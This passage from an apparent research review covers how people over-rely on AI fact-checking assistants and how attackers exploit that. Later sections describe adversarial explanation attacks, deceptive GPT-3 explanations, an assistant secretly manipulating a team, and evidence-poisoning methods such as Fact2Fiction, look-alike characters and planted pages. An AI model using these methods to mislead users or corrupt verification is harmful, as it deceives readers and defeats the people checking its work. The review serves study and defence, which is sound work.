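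Contradictions were a more useful warning. Three of the 12 explanations that GPT-4o wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which would put about half of South Americans in Brazil. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. The size of the effect is uncertain because it rests on only three explanations, but the result fits what Si and colleagues' participants said about how they caught GPT-3.5's mistakes.

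### Evidence on the same screen

Perhaps people ignore links because opening them is a nuisance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence beside the verdict, where a single click revealed it. They gave 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checks. For each claim, a small language model supplied a verdict, a percentage showing its certainty, and the two documents it had used.

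The experiment used a 3×2×2 design, combining three kinds of explanation with right or wrong verdicts and high or low certainty. One group read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the model's certainty, which could include conflicts between the documents. The third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone saw right and wrong verdicts at both levels of certainty. For each claim, they had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

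People accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They were more willing to follow the model when it reported high certainty, but the kind of explanation made no detectable difference. People who read an explanation of the verdict accepted 39% of wrong verdicts, and those who had no real explanation accepted 36%. In the experiments by Si and Kim, by contrast, explanations made people more likely to accept mistakes.

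Easy access to the evidence may be the reason. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. When participants explained their decisions, they mentioned the evidence more often than anything else on the screen. The AI's explanations also referred to particular passages, so participants could compare each explanation with its source. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic this way.

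But Warren and colleagues made the evidence available to everyone, so they had no group without it for comparison. The answer options may also have mattered, because people who felt uneasy about a verdict could ask for more research without deciding whether the claim was true. Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment did not have that option. Warren and colleagues' participants also turned down 27% of the right verdicts, so some of their resistance to wrong ones was probably general caution.

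Explanations did affect how much people read. 83% of participants with no real explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the other groups. Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. These correlations were weak, but the people most likely to follow a wrong verdict may also be the least likely to look at the evidence that would correct it.

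The researchers removed the publishers' names so that familiar outlets wouldn't sway participants. Some then tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style, and several treated statistics as a sign of quality. A document can contain precise figures and still be wrong, so showing readers evidence helps only if they can also see where it came from.

### Ten groups at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did include a group without evidence. They studied how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, a problem they call amplified oversight. Their test case was fact-checking sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence score was the share of runs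 that agreed on a verdict.

The assistant was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while people working alone averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority verdict for those 280 and the assistant's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

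They then tested whether the assistant could help people judge those difficult sentences more accurately, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. One group worked alone, and nine others, of about 70 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output. Accuracy clearly rose only in the group that saw the search results and selected quotations without any reasoning or verdict. That group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those working alone.

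When the assistant's verdict was right, seeing the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so seeing the evidence did no harm. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did best when the verdict was right, at 84% to 86%, but did significantly worse than people working alone when the verdict was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

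An assistant can find the right documents and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, which may be why the evidence was useful even when the verdict was wrong. In Harbourton, the assistant might find the genuine fare table but mistakenly read the row for paper tickets. A person who saw only the table could pick the correct row, but one who also saw the verdict "supported" might not check the table.

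Another group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This "debate" resembled Si and colleagues' contrastive explanations, and it produced neither over-reliance nor any gain. It contained twice as much text as any other kind of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people stopped reading.

These results apply to claims on which the assistant had low confidence. On easier claims, some of the other kinds of help did better than evidence alone, as expected when the assistant's verdict is nearly always right. The best thing to show a reviewer therefore depends on how likely the assistant is to be wrong, and the assistant can adjust for that only if it has a reliable measure of its own confidence.

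The benefit also faded with practice. In a follow-up with more people per sentence, combining the assistant's confident verdicts with the majority verdicts of people who had seen the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy. Many of those people had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from experience. In a later round, people working alone averaged 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer measurably helped participants with the difficult sentences, and seeing the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. Professional fact-checkers have far more practice than any of these participants, so a tool that helps the public may not help them, and may even make them less accurate.

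### Do people lose the skill

Someone who relies on an assistant every day may stop practising the skills they would need without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a four-week study at the MIT Media Lab. The 67 participants judged whether captioned news pictures were real or AI-generated fakes at the start, after two weeks and after four.

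In each session, participants first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, which tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

While the chatbot was available, talking to it raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, the Media Lab's own account by Conner-Simons, describes participants as "21 percent more accurate", but a rise from 60% to 81%, for example, would be 21 percentage points and 35 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers removed the six of the 55 items that the chatbot misjudged. The gain is therefore what people get from an assistant that is always right, and the experiment could not measure over-reliance on a wrong one.

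People judged items without help at two points in each session. On new items judged just after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session, a statistically significant drop. On items judged at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, it was 6.8 points lower, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range for that change ran from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about two, and accuracy on these items had risen slightly after two weeks.

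Rani and colleagues describe the score at the start of a session as the cleaner test of what people have learned, and any lasting damage should appear in that score. The start-of-session scores are good evidence that four weeks with the chatbot taught people little or nothing about spotting fakes, but only weak evidence that they got worse at it. The larger fall seems to be mostly a short-term effect that appears right after people use the chatbot and wears off before the next session.

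Fatigue could explain some of the decline, since people judged the new items at the end of a 40-minute session. But they were presumably tired at the end of the first session too, so fatigue or boredom would have had to grow from one session to the next, which is possible in a paid study that repeats the same task. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed steady. People who had given up and were guessing would probably have done worse on both. The participants seem instead to have become more willing to accept what they saw, which fits the researchers' suggestion that they had stopped being vigilant.

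The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the AI from that of repeating the sessions. Of the 105 people who signed up, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten for failing attention checks. Those who remained may not be typical. Google DeepMind's raters got better at working alone as they gained experience, even though many had also used an assistant. They did many more tasks than the study's participants, and the better raters may have been more likely to come back, but their progress suggests that using an assistant doesn't necessarily erode a person's skill.

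The assistant's conversational style may affect how well people spot fakes. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better afterwards. Giving the answer straight away was associated with poorer performance at the start of sessions. The researchers examined about 20 conversational strategies, so a few such patterns would probably appear by chance. Still, this pattern would be familiar to teachers, and researchers could easily test it by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers.

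Participants judged their own progress poorly. By week four, 18 of the 67 had gone from doubting the chatbot to trusting it. Some of them said it had taught them how to identify true information, but the group's scores showed no evidence of this.

### Better models and rarer mistakes

More accurate models should reduce the total harm. In Si and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 was wrong about 22 claims in 100, and people who read its explanations accepted its mistakes about 65% of the time, leading to roughly 14 wrong judgements. An assistant that is wrong about three claims in 100 can cause at most three wrong judgements, even if people believe everything it writes. For a reader who checks ordinary claims, a better model probably helps more than any change to the interface.

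A stronger model's remaining mistakes may still be harder to catch. Self-contradiction was the main clue that GPT-3.5 was wrong, and it also helped people resist some of Theta's wrong answers. A stronger model should contradict itself less often, and its remaining errors will tend to concern harder claims, on which people need more help.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence with recent models. The researchers collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, some about facts and others about matters such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The answer to each question was the one that a committee of three favoured most. Some committees worked without AI help. Others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short reason. Others had Google's Gemini divide the question into parts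 and fill in those it was confident about.

The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested by itself, their accuracy fell from 37% without help to 21% with Sonnet. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36% to 22% with Gemini, so both drops were about 40% in relative terms. These drops barely affected overall accuracy because the committees did better with help on questions the models got right.

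Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. Sonnet's three answers appeared in random order, with its top answer unmarked. On two of the question sets, when the top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. The model's top answer, when wrong, may also look the most plausible to people.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the drop. On some factual questions, the models used web search when tested alone but not when helping people. The study also did not compare weaker assistants with stronger ones, so it cannot show that mistakes become harder to catch as models improve.

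As models improve, the most likely outcome is that people will hold fewer false beliefs overall, while reviewers catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. That is a good outcome if those mistakes are scattered across trivial claims. But if they cluster on a subject where the model is weak, or on a claim that somebody has deliberately targeted, reviewers may offer little protection where it matters most.

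### Should people see the evidence first

Reviewers might stay alert if they saw the evidence first and the verdict only after forming a view. The experiments give some support to the first half of this idea. Google DeepMind's raters did better on difficult sentences when they saw evidence without a verdict. Si and colleagues' participants correctly judged 54% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong when they had only the passages, compared with 43% when they also had its explanation. The groups were small, so this difference is only suggestive.

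None of these studies tested whether it helps to reveal the verdict later. People might use it to check their own reasoning, or they might drop their view as soon as they saw it. In the Media Lab study, participants gave an answer before talking to the chatbot. When that answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and when it was right, they kept it in 99%. The chatbot was always right, so this was the ideal response, but it also shows that people can still be easy to persuade after committing to an answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research on other kinds of decisions in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. A direct test for fact-checking would give everyone the same evidence and the same verdicts, some of them wrong, and vary only the order.

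Si and colleagues' participants also took two and a half times as long with the passages as with the explanations, and a reader who rarely clicks on links is unlikely to study ten paragraphs before seeing an answer. A reasonable compromise might be to show the verdict first when the assistant has good grounds for confidence, and the evidence first when it doesn't. This follows from the DeepMind results, although it wouldn't help with mistakes the assistant makes confidently.

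Evidence is also of limited use if the search missed something. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages lacked some or all of the necessary information for almost one claim in five, and people who relied on them were much less accurate on those claims. If the Harbourton assistant finds last year's fares but not this year's, a reader can study the table carefully and still get the answer wrong. The assistant would need to state what it looked for and failed to find, which professional fact-checkers have also asked for.

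## Explanations written to mislead the user

Researchers have rarely tested what happens when someone tries to mislead an assistant's user. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, went through a list of 9,275 papers published between 2021 and 2025 on attacks against AI models and found only nine that dealt seriously with the people using those models.

The same researchers then ran their own experiment on what they call an adversarial explanation attack, reported in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026). In this attack, the assistant's answer is already wrong, and the attacker wants people to keep trusting it. The attacker does not change the question or the answer and controls only how the explanation presents that answer.

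Suppose the Harbourton assistant has read the wrong row of the fare table and labelled the claim "supported". Without interference, it might explain that the paper ticket went from $2.00 to $4.00, and a reader who pays by card might wonder whether that applies to the ordinary fare. An attacker could make the explanation read, "According to the transit agency's fare table, the price of a ticket rose from $2.00 to $4.00, an increase of 100%." Both versions use the same figures, but the attacker's omits the word "paper", which could have alerted the reader to the mistake.

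This attack usually requires more access than planting a web page. Fan and colleagues suggest that an attacker might secretly give the model instructions, retrain it on doctored examples, or tamper with software that passes its text to the screen. This would be easiest for an employee, a supplier or the assistant's operator. Someone with such access could often change the verdict too, so the attack probably matters most when a separate system controls the verdict, or when a planted page has already made the verdict wrong.

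### Forty exam questions

Fan and colleagues recruited 205 adults from an American university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person was assigned 40 multiple-choice questions, shown with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten were benign tasks, with a right answer and a valid explanation, and 30 were adversarial tasks, with a wrong answer and an explanation that argued for it.

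The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that developers use to test language models. One was about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 wrote the explanations, most of them two to five sentences long. The researchers used smaller models to help remove the least convincing explanations, as a competent attacker might.

Participants rated their trust in each explanation from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). They also gave a reason, such as finding the explanation convincing or unconvincing, being confident in the answer regardless of the explanation, or trusting or not trusting AI models.

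The main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = mean trust in adversarial explanations − mean trust in benign explanations

### Why a gap near zero is bad news

A difference near zero here means that people trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones, not that the attack failed, as it would in many experiments. Someone who could tell them apart might give the right answers a 6 and the wrong ones a 2, for a gap of −4 (wrong minus right). If the gap is zero, people's average trust does not indicate whether the assistant is right.

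Participants gave the explanation as their reason for about 65% of their trust ratings, for both right and wrong answers. These ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants relied on prior knowledge instead, their ratings averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near-zero gap may partly reflect which questions people didn't know the answer to, because participants chose a reason separately for each rating, after they had read the explanation. Someone who knew the answer would probably say so, and would tend to cite the explanation on questions where they had nothing else to go on. The results therefore don't establish that relying on explanations impairs people's judgment or that knowledge protects it.

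Across all the ratings, average trust on a seven-point scale was about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, so people distinguished between them only slightly. The study's summary describes trust as "nearly identical", which is accurate only for the ratings that people based on the explanation.

The gap also needs to be read alongside the level of trust. Participants who strongly distrusted AI at the outset had a gap close to zero because they rated their trust in right and wrong answers about the same, at an average of about 3.6. Those who strongly trusted AI had the widest gap of any group, −1.17, yet still gave wrong answers an average of 4.6. Fan and colleagues count these trusting users among the most vulnerable. They did trust wrong answers more than the distrustful group did, but they were also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each group seems to have had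 only about five people, so both results are uncertain.

### Expert style and hard questions

The researchers varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations. Trust held up best when a wrong explanation looked like expert writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and a style of reasoning suited to the subject. Flattery and emotional reassurance generally preserved less trust than a neutral tone.

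With the combination of features that misled people most, they trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than right ones. That figure is probably too high, because the features can be combined in 126 ways, with an average of about 45 ratings of wrong answers for each, and the highest of so many noisy averages is likely to be partly due to luck. The broad preference for expert style is more believable than the exact ranking of the combinations.

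Sources, figures and a sober tone also belong in a good fact-check. The professionals whom Warren and colleagues interviewed found citations useful because they could use them to repeat the check. Participants in Fan and colleagues' experiment could not easily do that, because the survey warned them whenever they left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left more than five times. The experiment therefore tested how citations affect people who don't follow them up. Unlike professional fact-checkers, many ordinary readers choose not to.

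Difficulty made a large difference. GPT-4o graded the questions, and the results were as follows.

| Difficulty | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| High | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |

People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard questions. This may be because a false explanation of a hard question only has to sound plausible and can skip the difficulties that a correct one has to address.

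The gap also varied by subject. Trust in wrong answers was 0.51 points higher than trust in right ones in business and 0.34 points higher in biology and health, but 1.29 points lower in politics and history. This is mildly encouraging for political fact-checking but worrying for health claims, which fact-checkers also see often.

### What trust ratings leave out

Participants rated an explanation but didn't have to choose an answer themselves, so the study could not measure the attack success rate or how often a person working with the assistant would have been right. Someone might rate an explanation 5 out of 7 and still check another source before repeating the claim.

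*Learning to Lie* comes closer to measuring the damage. Teams of three people answered trivia questions in a strategy game with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant manipulated the group's decisions using a model of how the players' trust changed, and it harmed the team. However, this attacker controlled much more than the wording of an explanation.

Another difficulty is that Fan and colleagues showed people wrong answers three-quarters of the time. Few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong so often, and average trust did fall from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. Users of a normally reliable assistant would have less reason to be suspicious, so a single false explanation might convince them more easily. They would presumably also trust its right answers more, so the gap between the two is hard to predict.

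The most serious problem is that the type of explanation and the correctness of the answer changed together. Benign explanations supported right answers, adversarial ones supported wrong answers, and nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation. People may have trusted the wrong answers because the explanations were persuasive, or simply because an AI had chosen those answers.

### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

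*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects using news headlines, which are much closer to fact-checking. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 true or false headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half the participants saw only the label, while the others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3. Roughly half the labels were deliberately wrong.

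One true headline, for example, reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The deceptive explanation was that the headline was false because the troops he visited were in Germany. A reader who only half remembered the trip might well believe this.

The study's regression results imply these average ratings after people had seen the AI's response:

| What the AI showed | Belief in true headlines | Belief in false headlines | Difference |
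|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 3.62 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Right label and explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Wrong label | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.22 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 | −0.28 |

The wrong label caused most of the harm. With it alone, people believed true and false headlines almost equally. Adding the deceptive explanation moved belief about a quarter of a point further in the wrong direction on each kind of headline, so people believed false headlines slightly more than true ones. An attacker who can change only the explanation can therefore still mislead people, but much less than one who can change the label.

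Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, judging by how much people changed their ratings after reading them. This measure somewhat favors deceptive explanations. People could already tell true headlines from false ones to some extent, so honest explanations often confirmed what they thought and left them little to revise, while deceptive ones more often contradicted them. But the deceptive explanations were clearly harmful, since people's ratings were 14 percentage points less accurate after reading one than before seeing any AI response.

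An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), discusses a parallel test in which 610 people judged trivia. A wrong label alone was enough to make people believe false statements more than true ones, and adding a deceptive explanation had no significant effect. The answer key was wrong for at least one item. The researchers counted "the black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that it is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. One bad item is unlikely to account for the whole result.

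Exam questions are arguably more like trivia than news. If the same thing happened in Fan and colleagues' experiment, much of the participants' trust in the wrong answers may not have depended on the explanations. The differences between framings suggest that wording had some effect, but measuring how much would require a group that saw only the answers.

### Bad logic and false confidence

Some of GPT-3's deceptive explanations were illogical: they would not have supported its label even if every statement in them had been true. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 labelled the headline true because the organisation was launching a bus tour with a different name. People believed false headlines about a third of a point less when the explanation was illogical than when it was logical.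 For true headlines, the difference in belief was not significant.

This resembles the earlier finding that people catch an assistant's mistakes when its explanation contradicts itself. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot bad logic. That should help against weak explanations, but a current model should easily be able to write an argument that follows logically from a false premise. A reader needs to know or look up the facts to reject such an argument.

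When a deceptive explanation accompanied a false headline, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the topic were slightly more likely to believe the headline, though this was one of several exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting the deception.

Fan and colleagues found that people who cited prior knowledge were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This seems to conflict with Danry and colleagues' results, but Danry and colleagues asked people how much they knew about a topic, while Fan and colleagues' participants could say they were confident in one particular answer. A Harbourton resident who follows local politics may feel knowledgeable about bus fares and still accept the false explanation, but a resident who paid $2.80 by card that morning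 probably won't.

### Making people distrust a sound assistant

An attacker may prefer that people ignore the assistant altogether. If the assistant correctly refutes the claim about Harbourton's fares, the mayor's rival benefits when nobody believes the refutation. The attacker therefore wants people to see the assistant fail.

In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues tested which failures do the most damage. They had 225 people identify birds in photographs with help from a model that was normally right 96% of the time. For each picture, people made a guess, saw the model's answer and then gave a final answer. In five of the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered the image so that the model got it wrong. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for others used a pilot study with 179 different people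 to pick images on which they expected participants to feel sure of their own answer.

The last ten tasks contained no attacks, and the model got all of them right, so rejecting its answer was always a mistake. People who had seen it fail on easy pictures agreed with it significantly less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones. They also said they trusted it less, though that difference could more easily be due to chance. It didn't seem to matter whether the model's wrong answers were chosen at random or picked to be as unlike the right bird as possible.

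The timing had a small effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model. It made no significant difference to how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Because every group experienced attacks, the experiment shows which errors reduced trust more, but not how much the attacks reduced trust overall.

The participants had watched the model fail in about a third of the early tasks, so it was reasonable for them to rely on it less. The attacker exploits that caution by making a reliable assistant look unreliable. In Harbourton, the rival might get the assistant to misstate something every resident knows, such as the name of the main street, in the hope that residents will then dismiss what it says about fares.

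False explanations therefore work best on hard questions, where people can't see the error, while attacks on trust work best on easy ones, where they can. Errors that people notice are a problem for an attacker who wants them to believe the assistant's false verdicts. In *Position*, Fan and colleagues argue that visible errors are self-limiting, because people who stop relying on an assistant can no longer be misled by it.

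An attacker might let the assistant answer correctly until users trust it, then mislead them. Lu and colleagues designed a program that estimates a user's trust from their past decisions and works out when the benefit of an attack outweighs its downside for the attacker. It did better than simpler strategies when that downside was moderate, but this was shown only with simulated users. *Position* reports a simulation in which well-timed attacks achieved more than frequent ones. With real people, *When AI Persuades* found that trust in one explanation depended very little on whether the previous answer had been right. This is some evidence against the idea that building trust first helps an attacker, although participants never saw a long run of reliable answers.

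### Checking or balancing the explanation

Fan and colleagues propose that an assistant should check every figure and citation in an explanation against its sources and mark those it can't verify. They have not tested this. The check should expose invented statistics, but it would pass the misleading Harbourton explanation, because the price of a ticket did rise from $2.00 to $4.00. To catch that explanation, the assistant would also have to check whether the evidence addresses the claim.

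Another approach is to show people more than one side. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that, of the kinds of explanation it tested, only dual explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that gives supporting explanations when a user seems to trust it too little and counter-explanations when they seem to trust it too much. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. In principle, that could help against both attacks.

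Neither remedy helps much if the attacker writes both sides, and someone who can rewrite one explanation can probably rewrite two. The opposing case would have to come from a separate system that the attacker doesn't control. An assistant that adapts to its user's trust must also keep an estimate of that trust, and Lu and colleagues' program uses the same information to decide when to attack.

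## Tampering with claims and evidence in laboratory tests

An attacker without access to an assistant's software can still change the material it works on. Of the 53 attacks that Liu and colleagues survey, 38 alter the claim, 13 alter the evidence, and two alter both. Researchers have mostly measured how often such attacks lead a program to the wrong verdict, but the altered text also gives some idea of what a reviewer would notice.

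### Altered claims and altered pairs

Attackers can reword a claim while keeping roughly the same meaning, so that the assistant searches for the wrong thing or misreads what it finds. In one test that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers rewrote formal claims in chatty language, and a search tool's success at finding the relevant Wikipedia pages fell from 90% to 72%. Other attacks add typos or replace a name with a general word, such as "Harvard University" with "university". Small edits like these still caused language models from 2024 to make mistakes.

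A reviewer can see an altered claim, but it may look like ordinary speech. Someone in Harbourton might really say, "Buses round here cost double what they did before Covid." A professional would undo most of the damage by working out what the post meant before searching, but a reader who pastes it into a chatbot probably wouldn't do this.

The attacks on pairs test fact-checking programs more than they imitate what a propagandist would do. In FEVER, the collection based on Wikipedia, certain phrases in the claims, such as "did not", happen to go with particular verdicts, so a program can do fairly well without reading the evidence. When researchers wrote new pairs of claims and evidence in which these clues no longer worked, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, to below 60%. A Chinese program's accuracy fell from 87% on its usual test collection to 58% on pairs written by GPT-4. High scores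 on the original collections may therefore be partly due to guesswork.

### Hiding evidence and planting it

Evidence attacks tamper with the documents used to check a claim, not the claim itself. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) reports that adding fabricated documents and altering existing ones each caused large drops in accuracy on three test collections.

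In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023) distinguished hiding the evidence that would settle a claim from planting evidence for the wrong verdict. They tested both on FEVER, mainly with KGAT, a verification program that predates today's chatbots. The attacker replaced genuine sentences in some tests and could only add new ones in others.

| Attack | Accuracy on supported claims | Accuracy on refuted claims |
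|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Hiding with look-alike characters, original replaced | 39.7% | 50.3% |
| Hiding with look-alike characters, text only added | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| Hiding by rewording, original replaced | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Hiding by rewording, text only added | 88.8% | 71.0% |
| Planting, original replaced | not tested | 49.2% |
| Planting, text only added | not tested | 51.2% |

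Hiding evidence worked only when the attacker could replace the original, because otherwise the program still found the intact sentence. Planting evidence worked almost as well when the genuine evidence was still there. In a stronger version of the planting attack, a single added sentence reduced accuracy on refuted claims to 44%. Whether an attack requires replacing the original matters a great deal on the open web, because the mayor's rival would have to break into the transit agency's website to alter the fare table, but anyone can publish a page that contradicts it.

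A look-alike character attack swaps a letter for one from another alphabet that looks identical on screen. A reviewer who opened the source would see the correct fare table and could read the answer there, although searching the page for "fare" might find nothing. The program still retrieved about 55% of the sentences altered in this way, so a reviewer would sometimes see a verdict of "not enough evidence" next to evidence that plainly settled the claim, a good clue that something is wrong. In a version aimed at the search step, the program retrieved only about 17% of the altered sentences, so the reviewer would usually not have this clue.

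The rewording attack is harder to spot because it removes the fact that matters but leaves text that is fluent and true. If the agency's page said "Fares have changed several times since 2020" where it used to give the prices, a reviewer would find the page accurate and might agree that the evidence was insufficient. The reviewer could discover the change only from an archived copy or from somebody who remembered the old page.

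The falsehood appears openly in planted evidence. A reviewer who opened only the planted page would see apparent confirmation, and would have to open the fare table too to see that they disagreed. Abdelnabi and Fritz left the effect on people to future studies.

They also found that planting evidence rarely turned a true claim into a refuted one. In one example, the claim was that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*. The researchers added three sentences crediting Columbia Pictures instead, and the program still labeled the claim supported. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the program was searching for any sentence that agreed with the claim and ignoring those that didn't, rather than being robust to tampering. That would also explain why it was so easy to make it support false claims. A person would have had less trouble judging the evidence, since the three planted sentences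 gave three different release dates, all years after the film came out.

### Splitting a claim into questions

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACT2FICTION*, tested whether agents are harder to poison because they split a claim into questions.

One example is the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker using a generic method might plant a page in which friends of Connery confirm the letter. A simple system searches for the whole claim and finds that page. An agent that splits the claim into smaller questions might also ask where the story first appeared, and the planted page doesn't include that information. The search instead leads to Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple, and the agent can work out that the letter was a joke. Splitting the claim makes a generic page harder to find, and less useful even when the agent finds it.

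Fact2Fiction, an attack designed by He and colleagues, predicts the agent's questions and plants evidence for each. They tested it on two agents, DEFAME and InFact, and on a simple system that searched once for the claim. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim had an average of 823 documents found through Google. They kept only claims that a system had judged correctly before the attack, then measured the attack success rate, the share of targeted claims on which the attack produces the verdict the attacker wants.

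| System | Generic attack, 1% planted | Fact2Fiction, 1% planted | Generic attack, 8% planted | Fact2Fiction, 8% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search | 42.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

Here 1% means about eight planted documents for a typical claim, and 8% means about 66. Splitting the claim gave the agents some protection from the generic attack, particularly when there were many planted documents, but almost none from Fact2Fiction. At 1%, planted documents made up only a quarter of what InFact retrieved, but the attack still reversed its verdict on 46% of claims and led to some other wrong verdict on a further 19%.

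All three systems ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Current models may well be better at weighing conflicting documents, so these success rates are a poor guide to how today's assistants would perform. The comparison between the two attacks is more likely to hold, because an attacker can prepare for any agent that divides its work into predictable questions.

### How explanations help an attacker

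Fact2Fiction also makes use of the explanations that assistants publish. Before planting anything, the attacker submits the claim and reads the answer.

He and colleagues give the example of a claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening. The assistant correctly refutes it, explaining that the bill puts minor limits on community gardening but protects people's right to grow food for themselves and to trade it. An attacker who hadn't seen this explanation might plant a vague statement that the bill restricts gardening, which the assistant could easily reconcile with its original verdict. The explanation shows that the verdict depends on the freedom to grow and trade food, so the attacker can instead plant the more damaging assertion that strict registration rules severely limit both. The explanation also shows that the bill's wording matters far more to the verdict than, say, the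 public's reaction, so an attacker who can plant only a few documents knows to focus them on the wording.

A reviewer who opened the planted page would find a specific and plausible account of the law. Checking that account requires reading the bill, which a professional would probably do but most readers wouldn't.

He and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security, and report that explanations raised the attack's success rate by up to 12.4 percentage points. The largest increase was against InFact with 1% of documents planted, where the attack succeeded on 46.0% of claims when the attacker concentrated the documents on the questions that the explanation showed to be important, and on 33.6% when the attacker spread them evenly. With 2% planted, the difference was only 1.9 points. Tailoring the content to contradict the explanation, as in the gardening example,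 added 1.5 to 6.6 points against the two agents at the planting levels in the table.

None of these comparisons shows what would happen if an assistant published no explanations. Even without an explanation, an attacker wouldn't have to spread documents evenly across questions, because they could often use common sense to guess which one matters. For example, anyone could guess that a claim about a gardening ban depends on what the bill says about gardening.

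Withholding explanations would also deny Warren and colleagues' interviewees the information they asked for, namely which evidence determined a verdict and where that evidence was thin. An attacker would want the same information. A newsroom could perhaps keep the full record for its staff and publish a shorter version. This is harder for a public chatbot because attackers and readers use the same interface.

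### ADMIT and the value of one passage

A second attack from 2025 suggests that secrecy would not protect an assistant for long. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who never sees the target's answers or explanations but can search the web and practise on a separate AI fact-checker. The researchers took 100 claims from each of four collections, covering general knowledge, science, climate and health, and tested the same planted passages on 11 language models.

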